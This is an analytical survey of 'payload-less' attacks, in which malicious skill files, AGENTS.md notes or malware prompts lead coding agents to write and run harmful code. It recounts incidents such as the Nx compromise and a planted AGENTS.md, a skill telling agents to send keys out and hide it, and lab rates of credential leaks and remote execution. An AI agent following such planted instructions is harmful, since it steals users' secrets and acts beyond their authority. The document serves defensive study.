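# Attacks That a Trusted AI Agent Writes Itself from Natural-Language Instructions

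## How an AI agent comes to write an attack from plain instructions

A payload-less attack is a cyberattack that arrives as ordinary prose, without the harmful code or command that security engineers call the payload. Its target is an AI agent, a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run commands and use the network. The victim's agent takes the prose as guidance for its work, writes the payload in order to follow that guidance, and runs it with its user's permissions.

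Most malicious software is written in advance and hidden in a download or an attachment. Defenders look for it by comparing incoming files with known samples or searching them for suspicious commands, and both methods need existing code to examine. *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines a new form of attack in which the attacker's package contains no executables, scripts or code snippets, and the harmful code appears only at run time.

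People use coding agents to turn written guidance into working software. An attacker who can add a paragraph to that guidance can have the agent write the attack, without exploiting a bug in it.

### One session, step by step

A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text. The agent framework, the software around the model, supplies its input, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Agents generally use the same basic cycle.

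Suppose a developer asks an agent to set up and run a new project. Some weeks earlier, the developer installed a folder of written advice on project setup, which includes an instruction to send the machine's diagnostic settings to a support server. The instruction may be innocent.

The framework places the developer's request in a longer prompt before sending it to the model. In Codex, this prompt contains the model's standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, guidance gathered from several sources, the current working directory, and finally the developer's request. Most of what the model reads at the start of a session is therefore text that the developer did not type for that session and may never have seen.

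Some of that text comes from instruction files, which are any text files an agent reads as guidance. AGENTS.md is a widely used format for such files. Its maintainers describe it as a README for agents that can hold build steps, tests and coding conventions. OpenAI released the format in August 2025, and more than 60,000 open-source projects have adopted it. The file is plain Markdown with no required fields. If it lists test commands, the agent will try to run them and fix any failures before it finishes.

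The developer's folder of setup advice is a skill, an installable folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the official description of the format, requires only one file, SKILL.md, which has a name, a description and a body of free text in any form. Agents load skills in stages. At startup, the name and description of every installed skill go into the prompt, taking up about 100 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per skill. When a task seems to match a description, the agent reads all of SKILL.md, and it opens any other files only as the work requires them.

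*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) points out how much this arrangement leaves to the skill's author. The author writes both the description the model uses to decide whether the skill is relevant and the instructions that follow, and nothing checks that the two agree. The user's approval at installation carries over to every later session and to later versions of the text, because it applies to the skill rather than to what the skill contained when it was installed.

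Once the prompt contains the setup skill, including its passage about diagnostic settings, the framework queries the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request asking the framework to act. Many models first write some reasoning or a plan, such as to install the dependencies, run the tests, and send the diagnostic settings, and at this point the attack still exists only as prose.

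Then the model writes the tool call. Codex's shell tool takes a command, a working directory and a time limit, which the model fills in as text. If the passage in the skill was malicious, harmful code first exists at this point, as a string of model output in the framework's memory that the framework is about to execute. The model may write a script to disk and then call it, or it may pass the command straight to the shell, in which case there may never be a file to scan. The framework runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the developer gets a message that the project is running.

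The model writes a new command in each session and fits it to the machine, so two victims of the same instructions may well run different code. A fingerprint of one victim's code would then be of little use to the other.

Li and colleagues note that when a skill bundles a script, the agent runs the script and receives only its output, and the source code never enters the model's prompt. A scanner can still examine that code. A payload-less skill has no code to scan, but the model receives its whole text.

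### When the same request is routine and when it is theft

Whether the passage about diagnostic settings is an attack depends on which settings the agent sends and who owns the server. Sending version numbers to a server owned by the developer's employer is routine reporting of the kind much legitimate software does. It is theft if the settings include passwords or the server belongs to a stranger. The word "settings" can cover both cases because programs commonly keep access keys and database credentials in environment variables alongside harmless configuration. The code would also be nearly the same in both cases, since it reads some values, opens a connection and sends them.

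Much of the benchmark in *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) relies on this ambiguity. It contains 30 injected instructions that no agent should ever follow and 41 that are right or wrong to follow depending on the circumstances. It pairs each of the 41 with two alternative security policies. For example, a skill for editing presentations includes a step that backs up edited files to a central server. Performing the backup is correct if the policy approves the server, but a security failure if the policy forbids transfers to unapproved destinations. When there is no policy, Schmotz and colleagues don't classify the backup as either. They reason that an agent should probably be cautious, but that a benchmark that heavily penalized going ahead would reward agents that refuse legitimate work.

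*From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) describes a similar backup step in a malicious presentation skill, found in an analysis of real-world skills. The step is mandatory and looks like a normal part of the editing workflow. This skill was not payload-less, because its harm came from its instructions and bundled code together. But even when there is code to inspect, a scanner that flagged every script that sends data to an outside server would also flag many legitimate skills.

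### Why a model has no firm boundary between data and instructions

Engineers have faced a version of this problem before. Telephone networks used to carry control signals on the same line as the voice, and people found that they could whistle commands to the exchange. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts that moving the commands to a separate channel stopped this. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which text typed into a form becomes part of a database command. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the typed values separately, so that the database never interprets a value as a command.

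A language model receives everything in the prompt as a single sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that inside the model there is no data and no instruction, "only ever 'next token'". *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) attributes this to the architecture, in which all tokens pass through the same attention mechanism, the computation that makes each token's meaning depend on the others.

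Frameworks do label their text. Codex, for example, marks each item in the prompt with a role, and the roles are ranked by priority, with system first, then developer, user and assistant. But the labels reach the model in the same sequence as all the other text, and how much weight the model gives them depends on its training. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats role labels and delimiters as good engineering practice but not as a hard security boundary.

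*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) ran 300 sequences of instruction text and 300 of user text through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, and measured at five depths how far apart the two groups lay in the model's internal representations. The distance peaked at about 0.91 at layer 8, then shrank at each later layer measured. The model therefore begins to separate the two kinds of text, but loses much of that separation before it produces output. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from one small model in compressed form, and a smaller distance between the groups does not prove that the later layers cannot tell them apart. It also does not rule out training a model to separate them better. LLMON attempts this by wrapping instructions and data in explicit tags and training models to execute only the instruction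 they are asked to execute.

Attacks that exploit the missing boundary are called prompt injection. In these attacks, a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. The term dates from 2022, and the earliest studies looked at users who typed the hostile text themselves. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first academic account of the indirect form, in which the attacker, without touching the victim's system, plants text where a model is likely to retrieve it, such as a web page, an email or a code repository. They demonstrated it against Bing's GPT-4 chat and code-completion tools, and argued that for such a system, processing retrieved text amounts to running arbitrary code.

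They also noticed that the attacker might not have to script the details, which bears directly on payload-less attacks. Given only a goal, the model could work out intermediate steps on its own, such as which searches to make or how to keep a conversation going. In 2023 this was a qualitative observation about chatbots with a few plug-ins, but an agent with a shell can fill in the details with working code.

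Prompt injection explains only part of the problem with skills, however. When a web page steers an agent, data has acted as an instruction, and a perfect boundary between the two would have stopped it. A skill consists entirely of instructions, and the user installed it so that the agent would follow them. Schmotz and colleagues describe a malicious line in a skill as an instruction within instructions. They conclude that defences that look for instructions in data do not fit this case, because the question is whether any of the instructions are bad. A model that never mistook data for a command would still send the diagnostic settings. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) reaches a related conclusion from an operating-systems perspective. It argues that separating instructions from data could prevent a large class of attacks, but that hostile data could still do damage, for instance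 by ending up in the arguments of a tool call that the agent was right to make.

### Whose words, and whose model

Attacks in which a model writes the harmful code differ in who supplies the words and in whose model does the writing.

In the simplest case, a third party writes the text and the victim's agent comes across it during ordinary work, as with the setup skill. The attacker doesn't need a program on the victim's machine.

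Malware can also prompt the victim's agent. In these attacks, a malicious program already running on the machine gives the agent a written request instead of doing all the work itself, as in the 2025 compromise of packages for the build tool Nx. Such an attack is only partly payload-less, because a defender can still look for the program that makes the request. But that program may not contain the code that searches the victim's files, which would normally look most suspicious.

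These two arrangements are central to the subject because both use a trusted agent. The agent runs under the user's name, often with access to the user's credentials, and it routinely reads files and opens network connections.

Other malware, such as HONESTCUE, requests code from a model as it needs it, using the attacker's own account. It does not involve the victim's agent, so it has to carry the code that contacts the model and the credentials for the account. The model's provider may be able to detect the requests and close the account. These cases are still informative because they separate the code-writing step from the question of trust. They provide evidence on whether a program can get past scanners when its last stage has not been written yet, and on whether a model will write that stage when no surrounding project makes the request look routine.

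### Text that points to code which already exists

Many malicious instruction files contain no payload but still fall outside the definition, because they direct the agent to download or run code that the attacker has written and stored elsewhere. Li and colleagues class this as remote code fetch. The attacker can swap the stored code at any time, serving something harmless while reviewers are looking. But the payload still exists as an artifact, and a defender who checks that location at the right moment can retrieve it.

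A demonstration from 0DIN, Mozilla's AI-security programme, is a borderline case. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) prepared a public code repository with ordinary-looking setup notes and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to get the project running. The agent hit a setup error and followed the documented fix, which ran a script in the repository. The script fetched a command from an outside record that the attacker controlled and executed it, giving the attacker remote control of the machine with the developer's permissions. Neither the agent nor anyone reading the repository would have seen that command beforehand.

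Hall and Engelbrecht stress that the repository contained no malicious code and that no scanner would ever catch the attack. The second claim goes further than the demonstration supports. The repository contained a script that fetched text from outside and ran it unseen, and a reviewer or scanner could object to that pattern without knowing what the text would be. Their recommendation that agents show the user what a setup script will run and fetch also depends on there being a script and fetched text to show. Claude Code wrote no part of the payload and only ran a command that a person had written beforehand. If the setup notes had instead described the desired result in prose and left the agent to write the command, there would have been no script to object to and no outside record to retrieve.

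### Older ideas that resemble this one

The closest precedent is the confused deputy, a program that has more authority than its user and can be tricked by that user into misusing it. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to update the system's billing file, which users could not modify. According to UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy*, a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing data because the operating system confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write there. A list of forbidden file names would have been a poor fix, since sensitive files keep being added and some users may have a legitimate reason to write to them.

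An agent with a skill is in much the same position, because it acts with the user's authority on instructions that someone else may have written. David C makes the same comparison but argues that, while designers can fix a classical confused deputy, a language model is "inherently confusable", so they can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and limit the damage. That judgement is about current models, and work such as LLMON is based on the hope that it won't always hold.

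Attackers have long preferred to use software already on a machine rather than bring their own, which security engineers call living off the land. They work through the shell, scripting languages and administrator's utilities that came with the system, all of which have legitimate uses. An agent is another installed tool of this kind. The older tools need someone to write exact commands, but an agent can work from a description of the desired result.

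Ken Thompson's 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described a compiler, the program that translates source code into something a machine can run, that secretly added a back door whenever it compiled the system's login program. It also detected when it was compiling its own source code, and added the same trick to the new compiler. A programmer could read every line of both sources and find nothing, because the malicious code was only in the compiled compiler. In a payload-less attack, the agent takes the compiler's place, but it translates the text into code faithfully and the fault is in the text. A reader has a chance of finding it there if they also know which settings will leave the machine and who owns the server.

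## Incidents recorded outside the laboratory

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public confirmation that a purely payload-less attack has succeeded against a victim's agent. Several recorded attacks come close. One attacker released malware that sent written requests to victims' own AI tools, Russian state hackers used malware that had a model write its commands as it ran, and someone planted an instruction file that led a company's agent towards a malicious package. All of these attacks also relied on prewritten code, which defenders could look for.

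### The Nx compromise of August 2025

Investigators have measured the Nx attack more closely than any other. On 26 August 2025, malicious versions of Nx appeared on npm, the public registry from which JavaScript developers install packages. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by Wiz, a security company that helped victims respond, traces them to a publishing token that the attacker stole through a vulnerable automated workflow on the code-hosting site GitHub. The incident is also called s1ngularity, after the repositories where the malware left the data it stole.

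Much of the malware was conventional code that collected environment variables and the victim's access tokens for GitHub and npm. The malware also checked whether the machine had a command-line version of Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q. If it found one, it launched the tool with permission checks turned off and gave it a written request to search the disk for certain kinds of files and save a list of their locations. The malware then uploaded what it had gathered, including files from that list, to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account.

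The agent therefore only searched for files, and prewritten code took them. But the search was the step that had to be adapted to each machine, and the attacker relied on the victim's agent to write the commands for it.

The malware publicly exposed secrets belonging to more than 1,700 users, and Wiz puts the number of distinct, verified secrets at over 2,000. GitHub took the repositories down, but more than a day later almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked. In a second phase, the attacker used leaked GitHub tokens, which the malware could collect without an agent's help, to make more than 6,700 private repositories public. These came from at least 480 accounts, two thirds of which belonged to organisations. A third phase began on 31 August and exposed over 500 more repositories from a single organisation. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations, most of which had not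 known they were affected.

The AI search contributed far less. Wiz obtained data on more than a thousand victims and looked at each stage where the search could fail. About half of all victims had at least one of the three AI tools. Claude was the most common, while roughly 15% had Gemini and 5% had Q. Some installed tools didn't work because the account had run out of credit, the credentials were faulty, or Claude required approval for the setting that turns off permission checks.

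When a tool did run, the model sometimes refused the request. Claude refused in almost a quarter of the interactions. Q, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly, and Gemini refused less often. Almost a quarter of the Gemini runs failed because the tool's default settings confined it to its workspace folders. In many other runs, with all three tools, the agent searched only Nx's own folder and returned the same 14 or 15 harmless files.

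The AI search led to stolen data in under a quarter of cases. Wiz counted more than 20,000 files from 225 users, containing fewer than 100 unique valid secrets, mostly keys for AI services and cloud platforms. If this count and the total of 2,000 secrets cover the same victims, the agents' searches accounted for less than a twentieth of the leaked secrets. The earliest version of the request targeted cryptocurrency wallets, but Wiz saw no successful wallet theft.

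These figures don't measure the technique's success rate. The attacker changed the request at least twice during the attack, and Wiz found that one change led to refusals, so the refusal rate is an average over several requests. The rates for refusals and folder limits come from different tools, so they don't show which would stop more attacks on the same agent. The largest obstacle was that half the victims had no AI tool to misuse, and that obstacle shrinks as more developers install one.

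A companion article, Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI*, argues that the attackers gained little by using AI in this and similar incidents, such as the compromise of Amazon's Q extension a month earlier. They could have had a model write the code in advance, tested it, and shipped it with the malware. Instead they got code that varied from run to run and often failed, and they left requests in the logs of AI companies that could investigate them. Wiz's best guess is that the attackers did it for the novelty.

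It also considers some practical motives. Many scanners may have no signature for a plain-language request. Analysts often run a suspect package on an isolated machine to see what it does, but the AI search would not run unless that machine had an agent installed. Security software on the victim's machine may also be more likely to trust commands from a familiar AI tool.

Wiz's judgement looks right for Nx, since conventional code did most of the damage, but it is weaker as a forecast. The models of August 2025 produced unreliable code, a problem that better models reduce, whereas the possible advantages in avoiding detection don't depend much on model quality.

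### Malware that has a model write its code

Other malware contacts a model directly rather than through an agent on the victim's machine. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) lists several such families and separates those seen in real operations from experimental ones. QUIETVAULT, which it lists as seen in real operations, matches the description of the Nx malware.

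PROMPTSTEAL is malware that APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used in operations against Ukraine. Ukraine's national computer emergency team reported it in July 2025 under the name LameHug. The program poses as an image generator. While the user works through its menus, it contacts an open coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, through the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. It requests Windows commands that gather information about the computer and copy documents into one folder. It runs the returned commands without checking them, then sends the results to the attackers' server. Google Threat Intelligence Group says this is the first time it has observed malware querying a language model in live operations, but does not report how often the generated commands worked.

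Administrators make requests like these every day, and the model received them without any information about the program that sent them. A scanner can still be made to recognise PROMPTSTEAL itself, because the program has to contain the requests and the code that uploads the documents.

PROMPTFLUX, experimental malware that Google identified in June 2025, uses Gemini to rewrite its own source code so that antivirus signatures no longer match. One version was designed to do this every hour. In the samples Google examined, its developer had disabled the self-updating function and limited calls to Gemini. Google concluded that the malware could not yet compromise a device or network, and shut down the accounts and other resources behind it.

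HONESTCUE is probably an experiment too. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes samples from September 2025 that request C# source code from Gemini. The malware compiles the code and runs the resulting program in memory, which then downloads and starts another piece of malware. The compiled program is never saved to the victim's disk, so scanners that inspect files there cannot find it. Google suspects that HONESTCUE is a proof of concept by a single developer or small group, partly because one submitter uploaded all the samples to VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files with many antivirus engines.

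Google also says that HONESTCUE's prompt "is not malicious in its own right", and that someone who didn't know malware had sent it would be unlikely to consider it malicious. A program that downloads a file and runs it could just as well be an installer or an updater. The request is as ambiguous as the instruction to send diagnostic settings. An analyst who has the HONESTCUE program itself can judge the request more easily, because the program shows what happens to the reply.

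PROMPTLOCK attracted attention in August 2025 as apparent AI-powered ransomware. It has a model write scripts that survey, steal and encrypt the victim's files. Wiz notes that it was part of an academic project, and Google lists it as experimental. Because PROMPTLOCK used a locally run model, no outside company could have refused its requests, kept a record of them or closed an account.

By 2026, malware developers were also using models to choose their malware's actions. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) analyses PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor that sends Gemini a goal and a structured description of the phone's screen. Gemini returns the type and position of the next gesture, and the malware performs it as if the user had tapped or swiped. The operators can replace PROMPTSPY's Gemini key remotely, so closing one account would not necessarily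 disable it.

### What real malicious skills contain

None of this malware arrives as a skill. The largest detailed sample of malicious skills comes from *MalSkillBench* (2026), for which Guo, Jia and colleagues collected 703 real ones from ClawHub, a public skill marketplace. They started with skills that security companies and others had already reported, looked for more by the same accounts or with related tags and topics, and recovered deleted versions from the files' edit histories. Two researchers then reviewed every skill by hand.

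Most of the skills (607, or 86.3%) relied on a fake prerequisite. The visible part of such a skill offers something useful, but its instructions require the user or agent to first install a helper program, which is the malware. These skills are not payload-less, because the helper program already exists.

The sample also comes mostly from two accounts, which uploaded 569 of the 703 skills (81%). About a third of the skills targeted cryptocurrency wallets and related data, and most of those came from one account. The 86.3% figure therefore mostly reflects the methods that a couple of uploaders chose.

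Almost no attacks relied on instructions alone. Guo and colleagues single out twelve skills (1.7%) that targeted the agent's goals, identity or priorities rather than the computer it ran on, and even some of these used code. One ran a setup script that changed the agent's settings so that every later session would fetch and run the attacker's code. Another used a helper script to rewrite the agent's description of its own purpose.

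Prose-only skills may be so rare in this sample because attackers do not need them, since a fake prerequisite lets them reuse malware they already know works. But the way Guo and colleagues built the sample would also tend to exclude such skills. They started from published reports, and security companies can only report what their tools and analysts recognise. A skill that contained only plausible instructions was unlikely to be noticed. The sample is therefore good evidence about the attacks that defenders were catching, but much weaker evidence about those they missed.

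### Instruction files planted on the victim's machine

In October 2026, a coding agent at an unnamed company tried to install function-color, a known malicious npm package, in the middle of a session. The company's monitoring software, made by Forever Security, blocked the installation before any code ran. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* traces the attempt to an AGENTS.md file in the user's Downloads folder, where the agent had started work. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes. The agent had read it at startup and was following its instructions.

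According to Forever Security, the file leads an agent to rewrite its own configuration, and the agent can then install malware or hand over its login token. The company ran the customer's file unchanged with Codex on an isolated machine, and Codex fetched and ran the real malicious package. The company also reproduced the attack on Claude Code.

This is a borderline case under the definition. The attack reached the agent as plain text, and the agent made at least some of the harmful changes itself. But the file named a package that an attacker had already written and researchers had already documented, which is why the monitoring software could recognise it. If the file had only described what the package does, the software would have had no name to recognise. Handing over a login token might not require a malicious package either, but the attempt on the customer's machine was to install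 one.

Forever Security acknowledges in its article that nobody knew how the customer's file had arrived. The headline refers to attackers dropping such files from the web, and the company showed that a web page can save a file called AGENTS.md to the Downloads folder without a click. This demonstrates a possible route but doesn't establish that the attacker used it.

The article also reports that about half of Forever Security's customers run a coding agent inside the Downloads folder, and that roughly a quarter of agent sessions open a real browser. Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, points out that these figures come from the company itself, which sells monitoring for AI agents. Its customers may well use agents more than other firms do. Cornelißen adds that since September 2026, Claude Code has read AGENTS.md files in folders that lack its own equivalent,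 CLAUDE.md, so one planted file can now reach more kinds of agent.

Other attackers have planted files that start existing malware. *Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026) describes a worm that used a stolen GitHub token to add configuration files for Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor and VS Code to every repository the victim could modify. Several of these files launch a credential stealer as soon as a developer opens the folder or starts a session. In June 2026, the worm reached 73 Microsoft repositories. It exploits developers' trust in their AI tools, but the tools don't have to write anything because the credential stealer is already complete.

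Google's report of 8 September 2026 describes a similar tactic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. A financially motivated group that Google tracks as UNC6780 has repeatedly compromised open-source packages on npm, PyPI (the equivalent registry for Python) and Docker Hub. Its malware, Dustmaker, adds or alters files in the hidden project folders that AI coding assistants use, where they blend in with normal development files. Dustmaker is a conventional credential stealer, and the group sells the AI-tool credentials it collects. Google expects imitators, partly because the malware's source code is now public.

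### Attackers' own agents in late 2026

The same September report includes an attack that relied much more on written instructions. A suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then built a team of agents from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of agent instructions. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that prepared playbooks in Markdown, the plain-text format that skills also use, directed the scanning and theft. The agents fixed their own errors and changed network addresses without an operator. They gathered thousands of credentials in under six hours.

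This technically resembles a payload-less attack because the agents turned written guidance into working operations on a real victim's systems. But the attacker had set up these agents for the purpose. The attacker could therefore choose the model and its permissions, and did not have to hide instructions from a user. The attacker also had to break in first, whereas a developer's own agent already has access to the developer's systems.

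*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) covers a report of 16 November 2026 in which Google says it believes it has found the first cyberattack that AI carried out from start to finish without a human in the loop. The attackers used a system that Google calls exploit_agent, which compares the code of popular software before and after each security fix. It infers what flaw the fix removed, writes an exploit and launches it against systems that have not installed the fix. The system runs on a mixture of leading commercial models and models the attackers host themselves. Data on one of the attackers' servers pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets.

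Wiz argues that attackers lose reliability when they leave the code to a model. In August 2025, the agents in the Nx attack often failed to carry out a file search. Fifteen months later, attackers were relying on models to write and launch exploits unattended, though results are still uneven. After the developers of the PHP programming language fixed two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and were probably AI-generated. Google also found that the automated tools leave conspicuous traces.

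However, the behavior of an attacker's own agent is weak evidence of how a victim's agent would behave. The refusals and folder limits that stopped many of the Nx searches were features of tools the attacker did not control, whereas an attacker who hosts a model can remove both. The autumn reports therefore show that models can write the harmful code, but not how often a developer's agent would write it when a malicious skill instructs it to.

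### A skill file with no known victim

The real-world case closest to a purely payload-less attack is a skill file described by Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026) in *Beyond source code*. They found it among files submitted to VirusTotal. Its instructions tell the agent to send API keys, access tokens and configuration files to outside servers, and not to mention this to the user. When they wrote about it in May 2026, the file had gone nearly two months without a detection. They also report that submissions of skill files with risky or malicious instructions had risen steadily since the start of 2026, though they caution that not all of these files were necessarily harmful.

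According to the article, the harm lies in the instructions, and it mentions no accompanying script. It also identifies no victim and no agent that followed the instructions. Attackers and researchers both use VirusTotal to test whether a file gets past the scanners. The discovery shows that someone wrote such a skill and that antivirus engines missed it, but Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra offer no evidence on whether anyone installed it.

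A successful attack of this kind could also go unnoticed. Wiz could measure the Nx attack because the malware put stolen data in public repositories, and Forever Security's software detected a package already known to be malicious. A skill that had an agent send a few keys to a private server would leave neither clue. To confirm a case, an investigator would need session records showing the text the agent read and the command it then wrote, and evidence that the data reached an unauthorised recipient.

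## Experiments on agents given harmful instructions without code

In a laboratory, researchers can collect the evidence that is missing from real incidents, because they choose the text the agent reads, record the commands it writes, and run the server that receives the stolen data. Most experiments on poisoned skills and project files give the agent some malicious code to copy or run. Liu and colleagues, who defined the payload-less attack, provided no such code in their May 2026 study, which appears to be the most direct test of whether an agent will write it itself.

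### Twelve skills and fifty ordinary tasks

Liu and colleagues wrote 12 malicious skills that contained no scripts or code snippets. Six were designed to steal secrets from the victim's machine, mainly credentials held in environment variables. The other six were designed for remote code execution, which lets an outsider run code of their choosing on the machine. The researchers paired each skill with 50 ordinary tasks from established benchmarks, for a total of 600 cases. The tasks included data analysis, general programming and shell commands. In each case, the user asked only for the ordinary task, and the malicious skill was already in the agent's prompt.

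The models were GPT-5.4 mini and two open-weight models, GLM-5 and MiniMax-M2.7. Each ran in three agent frameworks: Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw. OpenClaw is a personal-assistant agent whose users can get skills from ClawHub.

All runs took place in isolated containers, with a test server acting as the attacker. Liu and colleagues judged success by what happened, not by what the agent reported. They counted a leak as complete only if the server received the exact secrets that the skill targeted, and as partial if the agent contacted the server but sent only harmless or incomplete data. They counted remote code execution only if sandbox records showed that the agent had fetched code from the server and run it without an unhandled error.

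That last criterion means that half of the study is not purely payload-less. The six remote-execution skills contained no code, but they directed the agent to code on the attacker's server, as in the remote fetches that Li and colleagues describe. The agent wrote only the program that fetched and ran that code. In the theft cases, the agent wrote all of the harmful code itself, so they are the cleaner test of payload-less attacks.

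### Results by model and framework

Each percentage below covers 300 cases, made up of six skills with 50 tasks each.

| Framework | Model | Complete leak | Partial leak | Remote code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 mini | 65.00% | 30.00% | 39.67% |
| OpenClaw | GLM-5 | 56.67% | 35.67% | 52.30% |
| OpenClaw | MiniMax-M2.7 | 28.00% | 52.67% | 67.33% |
| Claude Code | GPT-5.4 mini | 43.67% | 11.00% | 5.33% |
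| Claude Code | GLM-5 | 37.67% | 17.33% | 2.67% |
| Claude Code | MiniMax-M2.7 | 42.00% | 44.33% | 64.33% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 mini | 77.67% | 18.67% | 46.67% |
| Codex | GLM-5 | 63.00% | 20.00% | 22.67% |
| Codex | MiniMax-M2.7 | 38.00% | 48.67% | 61.67% |

Across the nine configurations, the rate of complete leaks ranged from 28.00% to 77.67%, and the rate of remote code execution from 2.67% to 67.33%. GPT-5.4 mini had the highest average rate of complete leaks, 62.11%, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its training to follow complex rules.

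The framework made a large difference even with the same model. GPT-5.4 mini leaked everything in 77.67% of cases in Codex but 43.67% in Claude Code. The study included no Claude models, so its Claude Code results are weak evidence of how Claude Code behaves with Claude, the combination Anthropic offers.

### What a partial leak is

Partial leaks were common, especially with MiniMax-M2.7, where they made up almost half of all theft cases. Counting both partial and complete leaks, agents sent something to the attacker's server in roughly 55% to 96% of cases, depending on the configuration. The complete-leak figures alone therefore understate how often agents contacted the server.

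Liu and colleagues published the record of one such case. The agent interpreted the instruction as a request for basic facts about the machine, such as its name, operating system and current folder. It wrote working code that collected and sent these facts, but not the credentials the attacker wanted. The instruction was ambiguous in the same way as "diagnostic settings", but here the agent chose the harmless interpretation.

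They offer two explanations for partial leaks. The model may have failed to work out which data the skill was meant to collect, or its safety training may have kept it from collecting secrets while it carried on with the rest. Better models that misread instructions less often would turn some partial leaks into complete ones, but they might not do so where safety training was the cause. The published record looks like a misreading, since the agent raised no concern, but one case is not enough to show what caused the others.

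MiniMax-M2.7's low rate of complete leaks is therefore weak evidence of caution. The same model had the highest rate of remote code execution in every framework.

### Why theft usually succeeded more often than code execution

Theft succeeded more often than code execution in all six configurations that used GPT-5.4 mini or GLM-5. With MiniMax-M2.7, code execution succeeded more often in all three frameworks.

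Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the frameworks. They say Claude Code has strict controls that intercept attempts to run downloaded code, while no framework tracks what kind of data leaves in an ordinary network request. The claim about data is plausible, since such theft closely resembles routine reporting, but the claim about Claude Code's controls doesn't fit their own table very well. Inside Claude Code, MiniMax-M2.7 ran the attacker's code in 64.33% of cases and GLM-5 in 2.67%, whereas a control that worked regardless of the model should have stopped both.

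One reproduced refusal suggests that much of the protection came from the model's own judgement. The model listed the skill's instructions, recognised downloading and running code from an unfamiliar address as a classic attack, and declined to write the program. Stealing settings shows fewer signs of an attack. The framework also mattered, because GPT-5.4 mini and GLM-5 ran the attacker's code far more often in OpenClaw and Codex than in Claude Code. Claude Code's standing instructions may have made those models more cautious, or its controls may have stopped the particular programs they wrote. The reported rates don't distinguish these possibilities.

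### What two scanners found in the skills

Liu and colleagues also checked the skills with two scanners. SkillScan does static scanning: it searches a package's scripts and instructions, without running them, for suspicious patterns such as functions that execute arbitrary code. LLM Guard runs text through specialised classifiers that look for signs such as exposed credentials, forbidden code and known attempts to override a model's rules. A skill counted as detected if SkillScan issued a warning or a more serious alert, or if any LLM Guard classifier failed it.

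Neither SkillScan nor LLM Guard flagged any of the 12 original skills. Both did much better on two published attacks that carry code. SkillScan flagged 62.00% of the skills made with SkillJect, which puts the malicious code in a separate script, and LLM Guard flagged 96.00%. For DDIPE, which puts the code in documentation examples, SkillScan flagged 91.61% and LLM Guard 99.81%.

The contrast supports the central claim about payload-less attacks, since the scanners lost their advantage when the skills contained no code. It also agrees with the undetected skill file that Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found on VirusTotal. But Liu and colleagues wrote their skills to get past such scanners, so the 0% detection rate shows that evasion is possible, not how often other people's payload-less skills would evade detection. Even if the 12 skills were a random sample, zero detections would be compatible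 with a true detection rate as high as about 22%, at the 95% confidence level.

The comparison covers only malicious skills, so it does not show how many harmless ones each tool would flag. It also includes only two scanners, and detection rates vary widely between tools. *SkillSecurer* (2026) reports that static scanners caught 21–35% of prompt-injection and agent-control attacks in the benchmark by Guo and colleagues, while detectors based on language models caught up to 98%.

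### How far the study reaches

Every case began with the malicious skill already installed and loaded. Liu and colleagues justify this by noting that open marketplaces don't require a review of what a skill's instructions mean. The 77.67% leak rate is therefore the chance of theft once the agent has read the skill. For someone browsing a marketplace, the chance of theft also depends on whether they install the skill and whether the agent later judges it relevant to a task.

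The 300 theft cases in each configuration come from only six skills, and the 50 runs of each skill are likely to be similar, so the study is smaller than it looks. A single skill that never worked would lower the rate by almost 17 percentage points. Small differences in the table are therefore weak evidence, but the gap between 2.67% and 64.33% is too large to dismiss for this reason.

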